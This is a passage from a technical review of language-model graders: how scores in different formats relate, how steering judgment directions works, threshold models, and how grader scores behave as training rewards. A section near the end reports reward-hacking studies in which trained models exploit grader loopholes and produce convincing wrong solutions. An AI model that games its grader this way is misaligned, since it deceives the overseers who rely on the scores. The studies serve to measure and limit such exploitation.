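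Transferring whole activity patterns from confident "Yes" prompts into rating prompts had similarly weak effects. The expected rating rose for most pairs in about three quarters of the combinations, but the average change was less than 0.3 points in all but three. Feldhus and colleagues had predicted that the probability would spread over the five ratings without making a new one the most likely. That could explain why the most likely rating seldom changed, but a higher judgment should still raise the expected rating. Many items started close to 1, where even a considerable change in the latent score can leave the rating almost unchanged. This doesn't explain the grammar result in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average rating fell from 2.3 to 1.7, even though transferring activity in the other direction had flipped every verdict.

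### Separating the two explanations

A useful control would be to transfer activity from a good item to a bad one within the yes/no format. If this flips the verdict but transferring activity from a rating prompt does not, the difference in format is responsible. If neither transfer flips the verdict, the transferred components don't carry enough of the judgment to determine the verdict, whichever format the activity comes from.

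The successful transfers also need a control, in which activity from a low-rated item's rating prompt should leave the verdict at "No". If it also produced "Yes", the transfer would be disrupting the prompt rather than carrying a judgment. The paper describes neither control, so even the near-perfect results for Qwen2.5-7B are inconclusive.

The clearest way to separate the explanations is to examine the model's internal activity after a failed transfer. An analyst could train a probe on the model's own verdicts in the yes/no format and apply it between the transferred components and the output. If the probe now indicates "Yes" but the model still answers "No", the judgment was lost at the output stage. If the probe still indicates "No", the transferred activity did not register as a positive judgment in that format. The analyst would also have to steer the model along the probe's direction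 to show that this direction affects the verdict.

Putting the format instruction after the item and the question can also help. The preceding text is then identical in all formats, so the analyst can test how well one signal taken just before the instruction predicts the replies in each format. A judgment seems to exist before the reply begins. In prompts that gave the format first, Jang and colleagues read correctness judgments with an AUROC of 0.81 at the end of the question and 0.82 at the reply position.

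These tests should include items on which the formats disagree. Feldhus and colleagues paired clear opposites, such as one-star and five-star reviews, to make the circuits easier to trace. Inconsistent replies are more likely for items in the middle of the scale, where a strict threshold can cause inconsistency even when the output stage has no fault.

### A one-dimensional read-out

Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether a single number inside the model could serve as a rating. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in one attention head so that swapping its value between two items reproduced the model's own rating. This method needs no human labels, although they used the expected rating to decide which end of the direction meant "good".

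The table shows rank correlations with human labels, averaged over the five models. The labeled probe was trained on those labels.

| Task | Most likely rating | Expected rating | Labeled probe | One-dimensional read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Reviews | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Helpfulness | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Feldhus and colleagues emphasize that the read-out rivals the labeled probe on helpfulness, which had only 200 training items, and that expected ratings are better for reviews. But expected ratings beat the read-out in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions are for Llama. The read-out therefore offers little practical advantage to someone who can see the token probabilities.

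Evidence suggests that one dimension can carry most of the information in a rating. But the researchers extracted that dimension from rating prompts, so its accuracy doesn't show that the same number underlies the yes/no verdicts. When they applied a direction trained in the yes/no format to similarity ratings in Gemma-3-12B, the average rating changed by 0.002 points, no more than with random directions.

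### A common judgment axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found better evidence of an activation direction shared by two formats. They gave eight models 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models either chose between support and opposition or rated their support from 0 to 9. For each format, the researchers found the direction along which the activations varied most.

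The binary and rating directions were most alike in the middle layers. At the layers selected for steering, their correlation ranged from 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.76 (an angle of about 40 degrees), so a push of 1 along the binary direction moves the model about 0.76 along the rating direction and 0.65 at right angles to it. The binary direction could therefore steer ratings well even if the two formats score some items differently.

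The binary direction steered the 0–9 ratings in all eight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, where Feldhus and colleagues' attempt had failed or had only a small effect. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Lu and colleagues added the direction to the whole residual stream at one middle layer, while Feldhus and colleagues added vectors to selected components. Lu and colleagues also chose layers where the formats agreed and limited the steering strength to a range in which both formats responded steadily, so their success on the value statements was partly a result of these choices.

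A second task provides stronger evidence because the researchers hadn't used it to set the range. The same direction, computed from binary opinions about values, also shifted 0–9 sentiment ratings of news headlines in all eight models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", so it wasn't simply pushing the model toward one of the options.

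The axis follows the model's judgment more closely than the truth, as a measure of the grader's own score should. When Gemma-2-9B judged statements about the order of letters, the axis separated the model's "right" and "wrong" answers with an AUROC of 1.00, but separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.71.

Steering along this axis also affects written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to reason before answering and steered it toward a false answer, it often argued coherently for the wrong conclusion. For example, it claimed that "i" comes before "h", so "ice" would precede "house". If a grader's rating and explanation both depend on the same axis, asking for reasons may not provide an independent check on the rating.

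### Bias inside the score

A shared axis may carry biases as well as judgments of quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added misleading cues to answers without changing their substance, and had seven graders score them from 1 to 10. A note that 87 percent of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.6 points on average. A note that 92 percent had found it helpful also lowered them, by about half a point.

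In three open models, the researchers compared activations with and without each cue to find a direction for the corresponding bias. Steering along this direction lowered the scores of unaltered answers, and steering the opposite way restored the scores of answers that contained the cue. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect, but the direction for a different bias had 40 to 50 percent of it. Part of each direction may therefore lower scores in general, which is plausible because the researchers estimated the directions from cases in which a cue had changed the score substantially.

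Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change scores, not that the cues normally act through them. With that caveat, the results fit the earlier model of length bias, which adds a term *cx*ᵢ to the latent score before applying any threshold. But every grader in the study scored from 1 to 10, so the results don't show whether the bias is common to several formats. One could test this by estimating the bias direction from ratings and subtracting it during yes/no verdicts. If only the ratings improved, the bias would be an item-by-format effect.

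Steering can correct bias in comparisons too. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that steering vectors reversed up to 97 percent of verdicts in which a grader unfairly preferred its own answer, while reminders in the prompt reversed none. It also reports signs that this bias involves more than one direction.

### From circuits to thresholds

In the threshold model, an intervention that raises the shared score by *d* should have the same effect as replacing θᵢ with θᵢ + *d* in every format:

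P(reply ≥ *k*) = Φ(*a*ₘ(θᵢ + *d* − τₘₖ)).

In the earlier example, raising an item's score from 0.4 to 1.4 increases both its expected rating and its chance of a "Yes". The size of the effect may differ between formats, but the same change in score can't raise the result in one format and lower it in another.

| Finding | Fit with one score and separate thresholds |
|---|---|
| Directions from one rating task raise ratings in another | Good, but tests only one format |
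| Transfer makes "Yes" more likely without flipping the verdict (Qwen2.5-14B, similarity) | Good, if the item starts far below the threshold |
| Transfer hardly changes the chance of "Yes" (Gemma-3-27B, grammar) | Poor, if the transfer really raised the score |
| Activity from "Yes" prompts lowers ratings (Qwen2.5-7B, grammar) | Poor |
| Binary value judgments supply a direction that steers 0–9 ratings (Lu and colleagues) | Good, although the directions differ by 32 to 45 degrees |
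| Directions linked to misleading cues change ratings | Good, with the bias inside the score, but untested in other formats |

In comparisons, the choice should also depend on the difference between the two scores. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar prediction by having Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks. Adding a preference direction to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other changed how often the model chose a given task, over nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. This supports a Thurstonian account of these choices, although the model was choosing tasks rather than grading answers.

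If a prompt reliably separates good items from bad ones when nobody intervenes, its discrimination can't be near zero, so low discrimination doesn't explain why that format fails to respond to transferred activity. Either the transfer did not raise the score that the prompt uses, or the unusual mixture of activations disrupted the normal computation. Changing a threshold in the model would address neither problem.

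Even if Feldhus and colleagues are right that the inconsistency arises after a shared judgment, a threshold model may not be able to correct for it. An output stage that converts the judgment into replies in the same way for every item changes only the thresholds and the discrimination. But if the output stage also responds to an answer's length or topic, two answers with the same internal judgment can get different verdicts, and each needs its own format effect δᵢₘ. An analyst could test for this by grouping items with nearly equal internal signals and checking whether length or topic still predicts their replies in each format.

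## Choosing a score for evaluation or reward

The choice of score depends first on how the score will be used. A grader can choose well among four answers even if it has format effects that no threshold model removes. Perfect ranking is not enough for a good reward, because the grader's scores can still misstate how much better one answer is than another.

### What each use requires

| Use | What must survive a change of format | Harmless changes |
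|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N answers to one prompt | Order within the prompt | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt |
| Keeping all answers above a fixed bar | Order across prompts | One increasing function for all prompts, if the bar moves with it |
| Comparing benchmark averages | Ratios of gaps across prompts | One new origin and unit for all prompts |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model | Sizes of gaps within each prompt | A different constant added for each prompt |
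| Training with group-normalized rewards | Ratios of gaps within each group of answers | A new origin and unit for each group |

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) generalizes such comparisons by working out which changes to a reward each source of data can't rule out. A source is good enough for a particular use if none of those changes affects the result.

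Best-of-N selection has the weakest requirement, but the usual check, a grader's overall correlation with reference scores, can miss a failure to meet it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Most of the variation was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Picking GPT-5's top answer captured 21 percent of the gain from a perfect choice over a random one. In a test of five graders, recalibrating the scores with an increasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent but left the captured gain almost unchanged, as expected, because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores.

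### The unit of a reward

Many training methods reward a model for high scores but penalize it for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is usually β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under the standard form of this penalty, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) analyzes, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β).

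Training toward this optimum reweights answers the starting model can already produce, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out.

Suppose β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers. If their rewards differ by 1, the trained model gives the better answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 percent. If they differ by 2, the probability is 88 percent. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, but doubling both rewards makes the model favor the better answer more strongly. An analyst who knows that one format's reward differences are twice another's can compensate by doubling β.

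No choice of β can compensate for a change in the ratios of the gaps between rewards. Three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 percent after training. If a second format in effect squares the scores, the rewards become 0, 1 and 4 and the probabilities about 2, 5 and 94 percent. The unit of reward also has to be the same for all prompts that share a β. If a format spreads out scores for mathematics more than scores for poetry, training will favor high-scoring answers more strongly in mathematics.

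*InfAlign* (2024) avoids this problem by converting each reward into its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying an increasing transformation to the rewards doesn't change these ranks, so training depends only on the order of the rewards. But a prompt whose answers are all about equally good produces as wide a range of converted rewards as one whose answers differ greatly.

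### What group normalization removes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. *SetGRPO* (2026) notes that changing the origin or unit of the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged.

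The ratios of gaps between rewards still matter. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1, 0 and 1, while rewards of 0, 1 and 4 become −0.8, −0.3 and 1.1. Training leaves the middle answer alone in the first case and discourages it in the second, although the order is the same. The ratios can't change when there are only two possible rewards, as in a yes/no format. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) draws this contrast between binary and graded rewards in its own setting. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two answers per group, the advantages preserve only which answer scored higher.

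Group normalization can also magnify noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers eight answers, seven with equal rewards and one with a slightly higher reward. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference. Latent scores are particularly at risk because, when estimated from token probabilities, they almost never tie. Eight answers that all get a 4 produce no training signal, but normalization turns tiny differences between their latent scores into large advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than that of the group, keeps small differences small.

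### Scoring a new item from one reply

An analyst can score a new answer without refitting the threshold model. The analyst holds the fitted thresholds and discriminations fixed, multiplies the prior distribution of scores by the probability of the grader's reply at each score, and takes the mean of the resulting distribution as the answer's score.

With the rating thresholds used throughout (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), a discrimination of 1 and a standard normal prior, one reply gives these estimates:

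| Reply | Estimated score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 1 | −1.11 | 0.77 |
| Rating of 2 | −0.48 | 0.72 |
| Rating of 3 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Rating of 4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Rating of 5 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| "No" (threshold 0.8) | −0.34 | 0.87 |
| "Yes" (threshold 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.79 |

These scores are very uncertain. An answer rated 4 has only about a 68 percent chance of having a higher latent score than an answer rated 3. If the discrimination were 2, a rating of 4 would give a score of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Ahn converts latent scores back to the rating scale by computing the expected rating at the estimated score. The answer rated 4 then gets an expected rating of about 3.5, because the prior pulls the estimate toward the average.

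If every answer gets one rating from one grader in one format, a threshold model only replaces the five ratings with five new numbers in the same order, so it can't improve best-of-N selection. It can help when grader replies come in different formats, when several replies need different weights, or when the spacing of the scores matters.

Token probabilities remove sampling uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the prompt wording or the threshold. An error in the yes/no threshold shifts the scores of all answers judged in that format by about the same amount, so it hardly affects a choice among them. But it can change which answer scores higher when one has a yes/no verdict and the other has a rating.

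### Using uncertainty to abstain or ask again

The standard deviation of an item's score can help users decide whether to accept the verdict, ask again or consult a person. A reliability coefficient for a whole batch can't replace it. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.52 for both the grader's verdicts and error-free verdicts. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.7 percent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed. Zhu makes the same criticism of the 0.70 cutoff that Choi and colleagues apply to marginal reliability.

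*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* estimates the risk that a panel's majority verdict on an item is wrong. It combines three warning signs: a nearly even overall preference, a grader whose confidence conflicts with a prediction from the other graders, and sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Averaged over five benchmarks, the majority was wrong on 27 percent of all items and on 14.7 percent of the half with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing the half only by how far the panel's average probability was from 50 percent would have given an error rate of 17.4 percent, which is most of the improvement. Both methods need token probabilities, and neither can reliably detect errors that all the graders make with confidence.

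*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that the gap between the top two scores in best-of-N selection only weakly predicted when a second opinion would help. Using the width of a confidence interval, or disagreement between repeated estimates, worked better but still captured only 26 percent of the benefit of ideal routing.

### Reward models with learned thresholds

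Developers often train a separate reward model to predict preferences and use it instead of a grader during training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built thresholds into such models. Its data came from people who compared two answers on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model gives each answer a reward, and six thresholds on the difference between two rewards determine the probability of each level. This is an ordered-logistic comparison model, but a neural network computes the scores, so it can score new answers without further replies from a grader.

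When rewards and thresholds are learned together and the model places every training comparison in the correct category, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 reduces the loss further, so the fit has no finite optimum. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalize large thresholds. The strength of this penalty helps set the scale of the reward, which affects how far a given β allows training to move the policy.

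The paper reports results for 12 combinations of three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The version with thresholds symmetric around zero beat the best of three common heuristics in seven combinations, by 0.2 to 4.1 points, and trailed it in the other five by up to 3.9 points. This advantage is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

The paper also reports that thresholds made errors much less severe. For one model, the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average reward gap in those pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in the number of pairs is a clear improvement, but the drop in the average gap depends on the unit, which the penalty on thresholds may have made smaller.

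In another test, jointly learned thresholds predicted the exact level of preference for 30 percent of new comparisons, while thresholds added after training did so for at most 16 percent. Random guessing among the seven levels would be right 14 percent of the time, so the thresholds added after training may have been poorly fitted. As described, that procedure adjusted the thresholds but did not rescale the rewards, which would put a reward model with large gaps between rewards at a disadvantage. Also fitting a discrimination parameter, which rescales the rewards, would make the comparison fairer.

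The thresholds compensated for consistent labeling errors. When the researchers shifted labels by one level in some or all of the training data, average benchmark accuracy stayed between 81 and 85 percent, compared with 84 percent for clean labels. They did not train a language model with any of these rewards.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected level of user satisfaction as the reward. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages in real conversations by satisfaction, which produced 186,000 training examples with four levels.

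Peng and colleagues report that online preference training with this reward improved mathematical reasoning, instruction following and creative writing. Since the reward can't exceed 4, it compresses differences among very good answers. This matters less in preference training, which uses the reward to pick a better and a worse answer, than in methods that use the reward's numerical value.

### Optimizing against grader scores and probes

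Training favors answers that score well, including those that exploit the grader's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and uses the term reward hacking when training increases the average bias. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a grader's latent score rises by 0.5 per unit of length, and that two equally good answers have lengths of −1 and 1. Their latent scores differ by 1, so the optimal policy gives the long answer with probability 73 percent at β = 1 and 88 percent at β = 0.5. Estimating the latent score more precisely doesn't help, because the bias is part of that score.

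Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested a reward close to a one-format latent score. The grader was given a school mathematics problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the log-odds of "Yes", shifted, rescaled and converted to a probability. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after 150 steps of GRPO, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model. The last row is a control run that rewarded correct answers directly.

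| Source of reward | Solutions the grader accepts | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | Not applicable | 61% → 65% |

Calibrating the score before training did not stop the model from finding convincing wrong solutions. Better graders limited the damage, but none of the 12 pairings of grader and trained model raised average accuracy by more than 4 points. The control gained 5.4 points on a larger test set. A smaller model gained little even when rewarded for correct answers, so its lack of progress is not evidence against the graders.

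Ratings are open to the same problem. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small grader gave ratings from 1 to 5. Although it could see the correct answer, its ratings rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. Either a KL penalty or a penalty favoring solutions less sensitive to small changes in the model limited the exploitation.

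Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, looked for a way to predict exploitation. They taught small models to produce several kinds of empty or irrelevant answers at low rates, then trained them against seven graders. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs, always on hard prompts. On such prompts, an accepted bad answer is often the only rewarded one in its group, so group normalization gives it a large advantage. In all 12 runs, the first kind of bad answer exploited was the one with the highest product of the starting model's rate of producing it and the grader's rate of accepting it. The acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6. Multiplying the two rates is a practical check before training, but because the models were taught to give bad answers, the results don't show how common exploitation would be otherwise.

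Probes can also supply rewards. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct or retract its own false claims, using probes to reward good corrections. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward by changing its activations. The complete system, which also used probes to find suspect claims and to choose among 32 attempted corrections, reduced false claims by 58 percent. Training accounted for only 10 of those points when no corrections appeared in the text.

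Using the probes to choose among 256 corrections beat using Gemma's own 1–10 ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, while Gemma's ratings used no labels. Gemini also evaluated the results. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the trained model evaded the probes, but warn that further optimization could change this.

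### A decision procedure

The choice of score depends first on its intended use, listed in the table at the start of this section, and then on access to the grader and the number of human labels.

| Access | No human labels | Human labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Written replies only | Average several calls and paraphrases, or fit a threshold model if the formats vary | Map the scores to human ratings, starting with about 20 to 100 labels |
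| Token probabilities | Expected score, or a latent score if spacing or mixed formats matter | Fit human thresholds and, if the labels support it, a correction for bias |
| Model weights | Expected score, with an unlabeled probe as a comparison | With several hundred labels, test a probe against fine-tuning and simple cues such as length |

Closed models without token probabilities usually need repeated calls. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* suggests asking the grader for the probability that one answer is better instead. GPT-5's stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities.

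Graders that reason before scoring also need repeated calls, because each chain of reasoning usually leads to a single rating. In the running example, four independent ratings would reduce the standard deviation of a score from about 0.72 to 0.46. A grader that costs too much to run four times may be less useful than a cheaper one that gives good token probabilities without reasoning.

The number of formats determines whether a joint model is worthwhile. With one format, the analyst can use the threshold model to adjust spacing but can't test format invariance. With two formats and one reply in each, estimating each format's discrimination separately requires an added assumption. Three formats, or two with varied repeated replies, allow a real test of invariance. If the test finds large item-by-format effects, the analyst should choose the format that agrees best with trusted labels instead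 of combining formats.

The expense of scoring each new item often determines which score to use. Grading eight answers takes 8 calls with ratings, 24 with three single-answer formats, and 56 with every pair compared in both orders. On 7,000 pairs, comparisons captured 61 percent of the possible gain and ratings 21 percent, but with four answers and a fixed token budget, a full set of comparisons did worse than ratings. A sensible compromise is to rate every answer and compare only the highest-rated ones. Probes are cheap to run once trained. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000.

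Simple methods are a better choice when the grader is updated often, because a threshold model fitted to one version can give wrong scores for the next. Suppose a new version raises the grader's yes/no threshold from 0.8 to 1.3. An answer with a latent score of 1.0 now gets a "Yes" 38 percent of the time, down from 58 percent. A "Yes" should now convert to a score of 1.03, but the model fitted to the old version still converts it to 0.84.

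To detect such changes, the analyst can keep a fixed set of items from all parts of the scale and run them in every format on each new version of the grader. The analyst holds those items' scores at their old values, re-estimates the thresholds and discriminations, and checks whether any items still depart from the predictions. If the new version ranks the items differently, the analyst also needs to refit the scores. Fifty items with one reply each would often be too few to detect the shift in this example, since the standard error of the threshold would be about 0.26. Each new version also requires a new probe, but the human labels can be reused.

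### The missing head-to-head trial

A fair comparison of threshold scores, expected scores and probes would use one open-weight grader, because probes need its activations. The grader would judge several answers to each prompt, using the same answers in yes/no, 1–5, 0–100 and pairwise formats. Each format would have several paraphrases, and each pair would appear in both orders. All the answers to a prompt would go in the same set, either training or test.

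The trial should also give all three methods the same human labels. Otherwise, a probe could do better merely because it had seen more of them. With no labels, the trial would compare expected scores, threshold scores and a probe trained to predict the threshold scores. With 50 and 500 labels, it would use the labels to calibrate the first two and train the probe. A score based on length alone would serve as a baseline.

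The trial would then measure three outcomes:

1. Researchers leave out one format at a time, fit each method on the others and predict the replies in the missing format. The grader's agreement with its own repeated replies shows how much room for improvement remains.
2. New human ratings show how well each score orders answers within prompts, how often it finds the best one, and whether a fixed quality bar selects equally good answers in each format.
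3. Researchers use each score for best-of-N selection and as a reward, and people who don't know which score produced an answer evaluate the results.

The scores have different units, so training with the same β would mix the effect of score quality with the effect of optimization strength. The trial should try several values of β and compare trained models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. It also needs enough evaluation prompts for about 2,200 independent human comparisons, which would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 53 percent win rate from 50 percent. Training should be repeated to account for differences between runs.

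No published study appears to have run this trial. Prasad and colleagues came closest to the optimization part. They compared probes with written ratings for selection and trained a model on the probes' rewards, but did not train one on the ratings or fit a threshold model. Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores and probes on the same grader, but did not test them on a held-out format or train a model on them. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on data selected in different formats, but did not compare latent scores or probes. Afsharrad and colleagues learned thresholds from human comparisons, but did not do reinforcement learning.
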